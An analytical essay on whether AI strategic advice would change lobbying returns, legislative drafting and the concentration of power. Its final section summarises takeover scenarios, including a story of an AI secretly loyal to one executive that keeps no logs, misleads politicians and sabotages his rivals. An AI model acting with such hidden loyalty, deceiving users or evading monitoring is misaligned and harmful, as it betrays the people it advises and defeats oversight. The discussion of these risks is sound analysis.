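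Research on other subjects also gives much lower returns than 22,000 percent. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Silverman studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are grants Congress directs to a particular recipient. Universities with no local member on the House or Senate appropriations committees, which control spending, gained roughly nothing. Each dollar spent on lobbying brought in $11 to $17 for universities with a senator on the Senate committee, and $20 to $36 for those with a representative on the House committee.

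Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014), in *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying*, used stock prices to estimate what lobbying is worth to companies. In January 2006 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and the scandal made it harder for all lobbyists to exert influence. Companies that had spent $100,000 more on lobbying over the previous three years lost about $1.2 million more in value around the time of the plea. This figure is what investors thought the lobbying was worth, and they may have been wrong.

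| Study | What it measured | Gain per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Tax saved by companies that lobbied for the 2004 tax break | $220 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tax saved by the median company per extra dollar | $32 |
| *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* | Grants to universities | About $0 to $36 |
| Borisov and colleagues | Company value lost in a lobbying scandal | $12 |
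| Kang | Expected gain from energy policies | About $2.40 to $2.50 |

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) gives the lowest estimate apart from the figure for universities with no local committee member. It also comes closest to measuring how lobbying affects a proposal's chances. Kang followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, including those that never reached a vote. Each policy was a part of a bill that dealt with one issue, such as a tax credit for solar power. Kang used software to compare the text of different bills, so a policy that failed in one bill but passed in another still counted as a success. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law.

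Kang grouped the biggest lobbying spenders into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. In Kang's model, the probability that a policy becomes law is

*p* = (π + *F*) / (1 + *F* + *A*)

where π is the probability without any lobbying, *F* is the effect of lobbying for the policy and *A* is the effect of lobbying against it. Each coalition's effect grows with its spending, but slowly. Spending has an exponent of about 0.29, so a coalition that doubles its budget increases its effect by only about 22 percent.

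Even under the conditions where lobbying for a policy works best, spending $66,000 raises its chances by 0.017 percentage points, and spending $3 million, or 45 times as much, raises them by 0.05 points. Lobbying against a policy seems to work better. The same $3 million can reduce a policy's chances by about 1.2 points, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Across all the policies that attracted lobbying, the average effect was about 0.05 points. Opposing coalitions cancelled out only about 20 percent of each other's effect, so most of the weakness was not due to competition.

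Lobbying was still profitable on average because the policies were worth so much. The coal coalition spent about $290,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $800 million to it. If that spending shifted the odds in its favor by a tenth of a percentage point, the shift was worth $800,000, a profit of about 175 percent. After allowing for other costs and for how rivals would respond, Kang estimates average returns of 137 to 152 percent for the four coalitions.

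In the model, a coalition with an average return of 150 percent on its spending for a policy has no reason to spend more. The first tenth of its budget produces about half of the effect, and it keeps spending until another dollar brings in only one more dollar. This would explain why companies spend so little on lobbying fees despite high average returns, which is Tullock's puzzle.

However, Kang assumed that the coalitions spent their money sensibly. Disclosure records give a coalition's total spending but not its spending on each policy, so Kang used this assumption to divide up the total and estimate the model. The study therefore can't test whether the coalitions were overlooking better opportunities, which is where AI might help. It also covers only policies that somebody has already introduced in Congress, so it leaves out lobbying that keeps an idea out of every bill or gets it into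 one.

### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns on the 98 issues they studied. The better-funded side of an issue won only about half the time.

Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often work together. For example, drug companies formed a coalition on AIDS drug funding with activists who usually campaigned against their prices. Each company paid $5,000 towards the lobbying, and each activist group paid $500. They won together, so both rich and poor groups would count as winners in a comparison of winners and losers.

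Competition is the other part of the explanation. A well-funded campaign for change gives its opponents a reason to raise money, so the sides were of similar strength on most issues. One side was far richer on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side succeeded in five of its twelve attempts to change policy, about the same as the success rate for all issues, and in six of its seven attempts to keep the existing policy.

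These numbers are small, but money did have some effect in the study's more detailed analysis. A side that wanted change had a 17 percent chance of success within two years if its relative resources were well below average, and a 32 percent chance if they were well above average. That increase would matter a lot to a company with a billion dollars at stake, but it explains little of the overall pattern because most campaigns fail anyway and support from the president's administration had a much larger effect.

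Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues with those of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls and found that government policy tended to follow the positions of leading interest groups and industries. The two results are compatible. An industry that likes current law will usually get what it wants, because current law usually survives, but another million dollars may not improve its chances much.

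Hojnacki, Berry and other researchers who had worked with Baumgartner later described when money is most useful. They write that business can get the policies it wants when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents "can't fight every battle". Tax clauses and technical definitions often meet one of these conditions, and AI should make them much easier to find.

### Would better strategy release more money?

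Strategy can replace money when a group has a single fixed goal. Suppose a trade union wants one clause removed from a bill and expects to spend $200,000 visiting every member of the committee. If an AI system correctly identifies the two members who matter, the union may get the same result for $50,000 and have no reason to spend the rest.

A large company usually has several lobbying goals. If better strategy makes each dollar of lobbying more productive, some changes to the law that used to cost more than they were worth will become good investments. The company may then spend more on lobbying in total, even though each change costs less.

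Suppose AI let a coalition achieve with one dollar what used to take ten. Kang's estimates suggest that, if its opponents did nothing, the coalition's most profitable budget and its effect would both grow to about 2.5 times their old size. Even with that much more spending, an effect of 0.05 percentage points would rise to only about 0.13. If every coalition had the same tools, some of the extra effect would cancel out.

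The calculation assumes that companies already know where to spend. If they don't, AI could make a much bigger difference. For example, a company might have a choice of ten campaigns, each costing $1 million. One would bring in $5 million and the others nothing, but the company can't tell which one. A campaign chosen at random returns $500,000 on average, so the company stays out of politics. An AI system that could pick the right campaign three times in ten would raise the average return to $1.5 million, and the company would start spending.

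Now suppose each of the ten campaigns would bring in exactly $500,000. Better information would not help the company, because none of the campaigns is worth running. Like the company in the first case, this one has a lot at stake and spends nothing, so an outsider could not tell the two apart.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens once companies have good AI strategists. If companies were holding back because they didn't know where money worked, those that use AI heavily should start to spend more than similar companies that don't, and companies that had never lobbied or formed a PAC should start. Spending should also quickly concentrate on a few legislators and provisions. If companies were holding back because extra money achieves little, heavy users of AI should spend about the same as before, or save on fees, and few newcomers should appear.

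A third reason for low spending is that the benefits are shared, and AI would do less to change this. The 383 companies that saved tax without lobbying might each have known that a campaign was worthwhile but preferred to let others pay for it. AI could help an association identify everyone who stands to gain, but it couldn't make them contribute. It might also help a company find changes that benefit only itself, which would shift money from industry-wide campaigns to private favours.

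The evidence suggests that contributions and lobbying on prominent bills bring low returns. Large companies have had decades to find out whether contributions win votes, and they employ many people to think about politics. If easy profits existed, some of these companies should have noticed.

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when the organisations are smaller or the provisions obscure. Universities with a member on an appropriations committee earned many times what they spent on lobbying, while those without one got back roughly nothing. Some of those without one may have had other reasons to lobby, but a competent adviser should probably have told many of them to stop. Until recently, nobody could afford to check how a 600-page bill would affect every member of a trade association.

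Automating strategic reasoning would probably increase political spending somewhat, mostly on lobbying over narrow provisions and on contributions to the few legislators who handle those provisions. Contribution limits would keep the increase in contributions small. There is much less reason to expect a large increase in ordinary campaign donations, since most donors give because they like a candidate, and better strategic advice wouldn't make them like the candidate more.

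### The fight over AI policy

The AI industry should provide some of the earliest evidence of which explanation is right, because it has the best AI systems and a great deal at stake. Its political spending has grown. OpenSecrets counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. AI-related lobbying fees in 2025 and the industry's donations ahead of the 2026 midterms each came to well over $100 million.

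Much of the election money went through opposing groups. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single set of national rules for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. Public First Action supports candidates who favour stronger safety rules, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give the group $20 million. A large sum on one side was followed by money on the other, as on many of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied.

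The two sides met in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named one of the candidates, Alex Bores, as its first target. Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The attacks may have put some voters off, but they also gave him publicity and something to campaign against. He also faced several serious rivals, including a member of the Kennedy family and a candidate endorsed by the retiring congressman, so we can't infer the advertising's effect from his share of the vote.

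The contest may have influenced politicians who were not in it. A state legislator thinking about sponsoring an AI bill now knows that doing so could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. If that legislator quietly drops the idea, the spending has had an effect that won't show up in election results. Supporters of regulation could encourage legislators by showing that they will defend their allies.

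*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the AI industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and that groups favouring safety rules did well. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. These results suggest that money and excellent software are not enough for an industry to get the Congress it wants.

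But it does little to explain why the industry's groups failed. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, and Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group that supported many Republicans in close races would therefore have done badly however well it spent its money, while one that supported many Democrats could have looked successful even if its spending had no effect. Groups can also improve their records by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

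The growth in spending is just as hard to interpret, because companies also had more to fear from regulation. A better comparison would show which groups relied on AI to choose their races and messages, and whether they got more for their money than groups that used ordinary consultants.

Even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect in one election. Suppose a super PAC's help raises a candidate's chance of winning a close race from 50 to 55 percent. If it helped ten such candidates, it would expect 5.5 wins instead of 5, but luck alone could easily produce three or seven. The expected gain would be twice the variation due to chance only if the super PAC helped in about 400 independent close races. The House has only 435 seats, most of them safe, and in a year like 2026 the same party tends to win most of the close ones.

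## What happens when rivals and legislators have the same tools

The benefit of automated strategic reasoning depends on who else has it. When one network of super PACs raised more than $100 million to shape AI policy, groups that wanted stricter rules raised money too, and rivals should respond to better strategy in a similar way. If banks use AI to plan a campaign against interest on stablecoins, crypto exchanges can use it to plan a defence, and the senators both sides visit can ask a chatbot which side is right.

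### A contest between two sides

Economists study this kind of rivalry with a model called a Tullock contest, after the same Gordon Tullock who wondered why there was so little money in politics. Two sides want opposite decisions on a bill, and winning is worth *V* to each. Side 1 makes an effort *x* at a cost of *c*₁ per unit, and side 2 makes an effort *y* at a cost of *c*₂ per unit. Side 1 wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected profit is

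*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c*₁*x*

Each side adds effort until one more unit would bring in only what it costs. For side 1 and side 2 respectively, that happens when

*V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*₁

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*₂

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *y*/*x* = *c*₁/*c*₂, so side 1 wins with probability *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Adding the equations gives a total effort of *V*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Both sides spend the same amount of money, because the side with lower costs makes proportionately more effort.

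Say winning is worth $1 million to each side, and a unit of effort is one briefing that costs $1,000 to prepare. Each side then produces 250 briefings, spends $250,000, and has an even chance of winning. If AI cuts the cost of a briefing to $100 for both, each side produces 2,500. Their spending and chances of winning stay the same, but legislators receive ten times as much material.

The result changes if only side 1 has AI that makes strategic reasoning free. By the cost-share formula, side 1's cost per unit falls from 1 to 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of cost that used to pay for reasoning. Its rival's cost stays at 1.

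| Who has free thinking | Thinking's share of cost | Side 1's chance | Each side's spending | Total material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any | 50% | $250,000 | 1× |
| Side 1 only | 0.4 | 62.5% | $234,000 | 1.25× |
| Side 1 only | 0.8 | 83% | $139,000 | 1.7× |
| Both | 0.4 | 50% | $250,000 | 1.7× |
| Both | 0.8 | 50% | $250,000 | 5× |

In the third row, the rival cuts its own spending almost in half, because spending against a much more efficient opponent brings a smaller return. Its expected profit falls from $250,000 to $28,000. It would pay up to $222,000 for the same tools, even though neither side is better off than at the start once both have them. Lobbyists may all adopt AI just to keep up with rivals, so wide adoption would be poor evidence that AI gives them more influence.

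A rival can recover most of the lost ground without equally good tools. If side 1's AI made thinking free and side 2's made it ten times cheaper, side 1's chance in the third row would be 58 percent instead of 83.

Another reason the 83 percent is probably too high is that, in this contest, a side that doubles its effort doubles its odds against a given rival. In Kang's estimates for energy policy, a coalition had to spend about ten times as much to double its effect. With returns that weak, giving free strategy to side 1 alone would raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 54 percent if thinking had been 40 percent of its costs, and to about 61 percent if it had been 80 percent.

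### What the model leaves out

Existing law usually survives, but the contest gives it no advantage. One way to add one is to count each unit of opposition as much as four units of support. With equal costs, reformers then succeed 20 percent of the time. If thinking is 80 percent of cost, their chance rises to 56 percent when only they have free strategy and falls to 5 percent when only the defenders have it. If both sides have it, the chance is again 20 percent, so giving everyone the same tools would preserve existing law's advantage.

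Many decisions also have more than two sides. When ten equal groups compete for a single federal grant, together they spend 90 percent of its value on lobbying, whereas two groups would spend half. Cheaper research may bring in more competitors. If a group has to do $90,000 of research before it can compete for a $1 million grant, only three groups will find it worthwhile. If the research costs $9,000, ten will. The cheaper research then raises total spending, including the research itself, from about $937,000 to $990,000.

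The model's most important omission is the difficulty of acting together for people who have a lot at stake collectively but no organisation. In the model, a group fights as hard as its combined stake justifies. Real people are tempted to leave the work to others, and in the extreme case a group makes only as much effort as its most interested member would make alone. A million taxpayers who each stand to lose thirty cents would then fight like one person with thirty cents at stake. Cutting the cost of analysis a thousandfold would make little difference to them. An organisation that already acts for all of them, such as a taxpayers' association, could use the same tools much more effectively.

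### How much lobbying cancels out

Prominent issues often look like two-sided contests. The issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied had just over two sides each on average, and the sides usually had similar resources. Lobbyists also seem to respond to circumstances roughly as strategically as such models assume. *Informational Lobbying and Counter-lobbying over Budgets*, by Cameron and de Figueiredo, models competing groups that decide how much to spend on informing a legislature. The model predicts how spending should vary with the legislature's partisan bias, which party can propose or veto a budget, and whether the state budgets every year or every two years. Spending by 590 firms and unions in 12 states followed the predicted patterns.

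That makes it believable that groups would adjust to a rival's new tools, but it doesn't show how much of the lobbying cancels out. In the energy research, only about 20 percent canceled out. So even on contested bills, giving everyone these tools could change some results. Congress's indifference limits a proposal that starts with a 2 percent chance much more than its opponents do, and extra effort from both sides may not leave its chance at 2 percent.

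Counter-lobbying also takes time. After the GENIUS Act left exchanges out of its interest ban, the banks had to campaign to change the next bill, when existing law already favored their opponents. AI might have shortened that delay by checking each new draft within minutes for parties it leaves out. Where a bill has opponents, this kind of monitoring would help them catch up.

### When nobody is on the other side

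On some of the many quiet issues that Baumgartner and Leech counted, a single company probably cares a great deal and has no organised opponent.

A small change to the contest describes that company's position. Replace the rival's effort with a fixed number *d*, which stands for the legislature's own resistance, such as its crowded schedule and its staff's questions. A company that makes an effort of exactly *d* has an even chance. If effort costs *c* per unit, the company does best by choosing an effort that gives it a chance of

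1 − √(*cd*/*V*)

With *V* at $1 million, *d* at 250,000 and *c* at $1, the company has a 50 percent chance of success and spends $250,000. If thinking was 80 percent of the cost and becomes free, *c* falls to $0.20, the company's chance rises to 78 percent and its spending falls to $174,000. Giving everyone the same tools left the odds at 50 percent in the two-sided contest, but here it makes no difference who else has the tools, because nobody else is using them on this clause.

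Lower costs also make smaller provisions worth pursuing. A company in this model lobbies only if the provision is worth more than *c* × *d*, a threshold that falls from $250,000 at the old cost to $50,000 at the new one. A firm would now lobby for a definition that saves it $100,000, which it would not have done before. Thousands of such changes could go into tax and spending bills unopposed.

McKay's finding that contributions predicted amendments better than votes is consistent with this, but it doesn't isolate the amendments that had no opponents. There is little direct evidence on one-sided issues. Researchers find issues largely by asking lobbyists or reading news and disclosure reports, so the issues that get the least attention are the hardest to study.

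Clauses that benefit one company might attract opponents once AI reads every bill. A clause could be worth $50 million to one company and cost a competitor $1 million. If the competitor notices it and fights, the company still has a 98 percent chance of winning in the simple contest, because it has fifty times as much at stake. But the competitor could also tell a newspaper. Many of these clauses pass because the legislator who proposes them expects no publicity, and an embarrassing article may do more to stop one than $1 million of lobbying. A watchdog could also use AI to find these clauses and publicise them on behalf of taxpayers who would never organise.

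### The lawyers who check the bills

If rivals produce much more text, somebody in the legislature has to deal with it. In the House of Representatives, much of that work goes to the lawyers of the Office of the Legislative Counsel. During the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 bills that members introduced (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). The office had about 68 attorneys at the time, so each averaged more than one bill or amendment a day, including weekends.

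Burke, who heads the office, did not blame AI for these numbers. The number of bills introduced in the House had risen in each Congress since 2015 and had passed 9,000 by 2020, before ChatGPT was available. The office was hiring quickly to keep up, but the attorneys who know an area of law best also have to train the newcomers in it, which Burke called a "training bottleneck". The office had 78 attorneys when he testified again in March 2026, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026).

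In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico that AI was making the office's work harder. According to Stan, Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* relays the complaint that groups outside Congress now add to the problem too, by getting legislative language from Claude or ChatGPT.

An adviser to the office said that AI drafts take longer to repair than to write afresh, which is plausible but isn't a measurement. A lawyer who starts from a member's idea can ask what the member wants, but one who starts from twenty pages of AI text has to work out which choices came from the member, which came from the software, and whether anyone noticed the difference. Better models would remove many wrong citations, but they could make this problem worse, because an unintended policy choice is harder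 to spot in a polished draft.

Requests have risen only slightly so far. Burke reported a 72 percent rise in the first 60 days of 2025 compared with the same period two years earlier, from 3,271 requests to 5,623, which Gizmodo wrongly presents as the increase for the whole year. Over the first 13 months, the rise was only 5.7 percent. If the two counts cover the same kinds of request, the office received about 6 percent fewer after the first 60 days than in the same months of the previous Congress. A new president and a new Senate majority probably contributed more to the early rise than chatbots did.

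Counting requests could still miss an increase in the office's workload. If one request in five arrived as an AI draft that took 50 percent longer to fix than to write from scratch, the office would have 10 percent more work from the same number of requests. Comparing the hours attorneys spend on AI drafts and on ordinary requests of similar difficulty would show whether the drafts add work.

By April 2025 the office had responded to overwork by creating a "formatting only" track, which puts a congressional office's draft text into the proper form without legal review. This is sensible if a member only wants to introduce a bill to make a point. But it also matters a great deal for lobbyists, because an outside group's AI-written text can become an introduced bill without any of the office's lawyers considering what it does. The bill would still go to a committee, although an obscure clause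 may not get much attention there either.

### Chatbots on the staff

A few years ago, legislators were nearly the only people in lobbying without AI, but that is no longer true. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) described software marketed to lobbyists as able to search the 2,500-page annual defence bill in seconds for everything relevant to each client. Congressional staff had limited access to such tools.

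By 2026 both chambers of Congress had approved several chatbots. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, is based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. One Republican aide uses it to write amendments to spending bills. A subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. One of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staffers pasted a chatbot's reply into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill, leaving in the time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

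House rules let AI help write a bill but not finalise it. Nobody the Post asked could name a case of either chamber formally disciplining a staffer for breaking its AI rules, and most staffers said they didn't know the rules. It is also unclear what counts as finalising, since an aide who reads an AI draft for two minutes and approves it has complied, at least on paper.

The tools approved for congressional staff lag behind those lobbyists can buy. Aubrey Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that approval of a new tool often takes more than a year. Wilson, who trains congressional staff for the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, said staff at every session report feeling behind and unsure what they may use. Her organisation was promoting a new office to fix this, so it had a reason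 to stress the gap, but the Senate's lack of access to more advanced tools also suggests one exists. In the contest model, even a modest gap in costs gives the lobbyist an edge, and AI can change considerably during a year-long approval process.

Some staff have worked around the delay themselves. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a communications director who built a bot to track the House floor in real time after a colleague asked how to find out which bills were coming up the following week. Lobbying firms have long paid people to watch for upcoming bills.

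Legislators have also begun using AI for strategy. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule requires every provision to affect the budget. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that a group of House Republicans built a tool to write text that complies with the rule. A summary of their plan says it would also "preempt Democrat challenges". Democrats could build a tool to find the provisions most open to challenge. If both tools worked well, each party would be better prepared to argue over roughly the same borderline clauses.

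State legislatures may be changing faster, because many of their members have almost no staff. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey which found that 44 percent of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent the year before. South Dakota has about 60 legislative staff. Kent Roe, one of its representatives, runs first drafts of bills through the chatbot Grok to check whether other states have passed similar laws and whether the text might be unconstitutional. He sometimes repeats a prompt ten or even a hundred times to see which answer holds up. Repetition catches random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes every time.

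### Does it restore capacity or give outsiders another way in?

Legislators rely on lobbyists partly because they lack the resources to do the work themselves. AI should reduce that dependence. A member with no staff who can use AI to research a bill in an evening needs a trade association's free draft less, and can also question what the association says. Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative in Vermont, told The Economist that she checks lobbyists' claims with AI during committee hearings and has caught some of them lying. Larreal reports that U.S. Senator Angus King consulted Claude during a hearing for figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. King finds it very useful for data but is careful with its analysis.

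This would be most valuable on one-sided issues, where an aide can ask an AI model for the best case against a clause that no organised group opposes. In the model of the lone company, that raises *d*, the office's resistance. But the company's chance depends on *c* × *d*, so if its costs *c* fall to a fifth, *d* has to rise fivefold just to keep the chance at 50 percent. Doubling *d* would lower the chance only from 78 to 68 percent.

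Checking a lobbyist's facts is also easier than finding out whom a clause would hurt. Priestley can look up a false statistic, but a lobbyist can mislead a committee using only true statements, by leaving out someone the clause would hurt. Working out who is affected was the harder task for the small model that Le and colleagues trained, though current frontier models are probably better at it. An office would still have to ask who is affected, even when a clause looks harmless.

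The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has been reluctant to rely on AI. Over two years it tested six language models on 3,000 bill summaries, and fewer than 3 percent met its standards, according to Legis1, a company that sells political data. Some of those models are now old. Wilson objects to the standard because thousands of bills still have no summary. For an aide who has to advise a member by the afternoon, a summary with a small mistake may be better than none, but it is worse than none if the mistake is in a clause that a lobbyist wanted to go unnoticed.

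Legislators' use of chatbots also gives outsiders a new way to influence them. Chatbots that search the web depend on what others have published, as Hall's lab found when models in Japan favoured a party whose newspaper was free to read. An industry association could publish a careful, free analysis of every clause it cares about and expect some of it to reach legislators through their own chatbots. If nobody else has written about a subject, that analysis might be the chatbot's main source. The senator would then receive the association's argument from a tool she had chosen, without knowing that a lobbyist wrote it. An office can reduce this risk by asking the chatbot for its sources and reading them, but this takes some of the time that AI was meant to save.

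Staff may also learn less. People told Politico that aides who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. An aide who asked a chatbot for a definition probably won't notice when a lobbyist's small amendment changes it, though one who had struggled with the definition for a week would.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how the House used to draft tax law. For much of the postwar period, Ward Hussey was its main drafter. Members first agreed on a policy in plain terms, and Hussey then questioned their staff about its consequences and alternatives before writing any statutory text. Congress had largely abandoned this order by the mid-1990s, when the House tax committee began to require full legislative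 language before its markups. Asking a chatbot to turn an idea straight into a bill removes what remains of the questioning. But the same chatbot could do the questioning if an aide asked it to find every undecided point before drafting anything.

The Legislative Counsel's software, the Comparative Print Suite, shows how a proposal would change existing law and, Engadget reports, returns an error when it can't tell where a change belongs. A general chatbot is more likely to guess. An error forces somebody to settle the question, and that person may then learn what the clause is for.

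AI therefore seems likely to add most to the capacity of legislators who have the least. A South Dakota senator with no full-time staff has no drafting team to lose, and her main alternative to AI was often text from a lobbyist or another state. The balance is less clear in Congress, because AI drafts can use up the time of lawyers who are better than the software at finding out what a member wants. AI probably brings less benefit and less risk to parliaments where government lawyers draft nearly all successful bills, as in Britain.

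One response is to keep AI out of drafting. WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that a state lawmaker has proposed a constitutional amendment to do this, arguing that AI "is not the 4th branch of government". Such a ban would be easiest to enforce against the legislature's own employees and very hard to enforce against a trade association that wrote a clause with AI, had a lawyer edit it and emailed it to a friendly member. Unless the ban also reached that clause, it would take the tools away from the people who have to check lobbyists' work while lobbyists kept using them.

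## What this implies for the concentration of power

A ban on AI drafting would treat every legislator alike, but a small group with sole use of AI systems clearly better than everyone else's would create a more serious imbalance. Some researchers fear that such a group could gain control of a country largely through ordinary politics, by winning elections, lobbying and exploiting legal loopholes, until nobody else could check it. Winning many favours doesn't give a group that kind of control. A company with twenty tax breaks is richer, for example, but its opponents can still block another.

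### Three routes to control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out the argument in detail. It is a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI more capable than people might change society. Much of the report covers robot soldiers, hacking and AI systems with hidden loyalties, but part covers political strategy and persuasion.

Forethought expects very few people to end up with the best AI systems, whereas rivals could keep one another in check if everyone had superhuman political strategists. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies at the frontier, or a government could merge the leading companies for security. Within a company, AI might replace most of the researchers who now use its newest models, and the company might restrict those models because they are dangerous. A chief executive could still insist on using them without monitoring, perhaps arguing that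 monitoring slows work down. A head of state could make the same demand, citing national security.

Forethought imagines a head of state who centralises AI development and becomes the sole user of a huge AI workforce skilled in strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides, and he takes selected opponents to court. Eventually he faces so little effective opposition that he can dissolve the legislature. He also spies on the population and stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers, so even this example goes well beyond ordinary politics. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much better than people AI will be at campaigning and deal-making.

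Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks power could become concentrated without anything that looks like a coup. Her article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, describes three processes that could reinforce one another: small groups seize institutions, become enormously rich, and make it harder for everyone else to see what is happening. She gives the example of lobbying, where AI could make an intensive, personal effort to win over each member of Congress, including offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. She adds that this may not work much better than what people already do.

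In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI systems run by large technology companies. These systems favour politicians who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete to offer better state payments. Voters are getting richer and accept this arrangement, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

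Hadshar's argument depends on money becoming easier to turn into work. Today, a billionaire who wants ten thousand good strategists has to find, hire and manage them. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies. Governments might also come to depend on AI companies for revenue. Hadshar compares this with oil, which she says provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and about 70 percent in the Gulf states. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, so the comparison can't show how much dependence is too much. But a government that got most of its revenue from three companies would presumably give those companies ready access to its officials.

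*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a story about one executive from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that others can't reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is power-hungry.

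In July 2027, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He has an AI assistant that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he uses it to make the company's next systems secretly loyal to him. The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the AI talks the committee's more ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves. The AI and the committee lobby for a single national project, and the president effectively shuts down the American competitors, which are three to six months behind. Politicians of every kind take advice from the same AI, which gives its best help to the executive and his allies and quietly sabotages his rivals. A politician close to the executive wins the 2028 presidential election, and the executive gradually replaces the new president's advisers with his own people.

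### What AI supplies in each account

| Lever | Forethought's head of state | Hadshar's technology companies | Kastner's chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | AI supplies it | AI supplies it, partly through advisers that others use | AI supplies it, mostly through advisers that others use |
| Targeting | AI supplies it | AI supplies it | AI supplies it |
| Access | Comes with the office | Comes with wealth and the government's need for revenue | Already has weekly briefings with officials |
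| Money | Already has a party and a state budget | AI supplies it as profit | Already has a rich company, which AI makes richer |
| Relationships | Already has a party, and AI can replace disloyal staff | Makes deals with other powerful people | Already has political allies, one of whom becomes president |
| Timing | Already has influence over the agenda, and invents a crisis | AI lets the companies react faster than others | AI helps him act before the government does |

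In all three accounts, AI supplies the information and targeting, the levers whose cost automation should reduce most. The head of state and the chief executive have political access from the start, and the companies in Hadshar's account gain it by becoming too important to ignore. The accounts are therefore consistent with the evidence that better analysis rarely gets an unknown group a meeting with a senator.

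Kastner's executive doesn't need senators to trust him, as an ordinary lobbyist would, because they trust an AI that secretly works for him. In the contest model, the odds returned to even when rivals had equal tools, but a rival who buys OpenBrain's system gets bad advice. Most of the executive's advantage therefore comes from the AI's hidden loyalty. If he only had a better strategist, his rivals could use somewhat worse ones that were at least on their side.

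### Can better strategy shift the balance that far?

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that slight sabotage and slightly biased media could improve the executive's chances by more than a "Bayes factor of 10", which means multiplying the odds (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by ten. That would raise a chance of 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, and a chance of 1 percent to about 9 percent. The commenter thought the executive's chances without secret loyalty were too low for a factor of ten to make success likely, but had little confidence in this view.

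If the executive started with a 10 percent chance, the same factor would raise it to 53 percent, so much of the disagreement is about his starting chance. Kastner replied that the executive is already powerful and prestigious, and could rise some way with luck and political skill alone. The commenter objected that a 10 percent chance without any secret loyalty would be alarming enough.

The commenter also compared the AI with TikTok, which a few years ago could have quietly promoted politicians friendly to China. The commenter didn't think the app could have put one in power, even one who started from a position as strong as the executive's, because the people losing power would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Another commenter pointed out that although AI can nudge large groups, there is little evidence that it can get a particular person to do a particular thing. The lobbying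 experiments, in which expertise had no detectable effect on legislators, support that doubt.

Kastner answered that an AI might need no more political skill than the best human politicians have, if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. No lobbyist has ever had that combination. But the AI would already have to be advising nearly everyone, which is a much stronger condition than having the best model.

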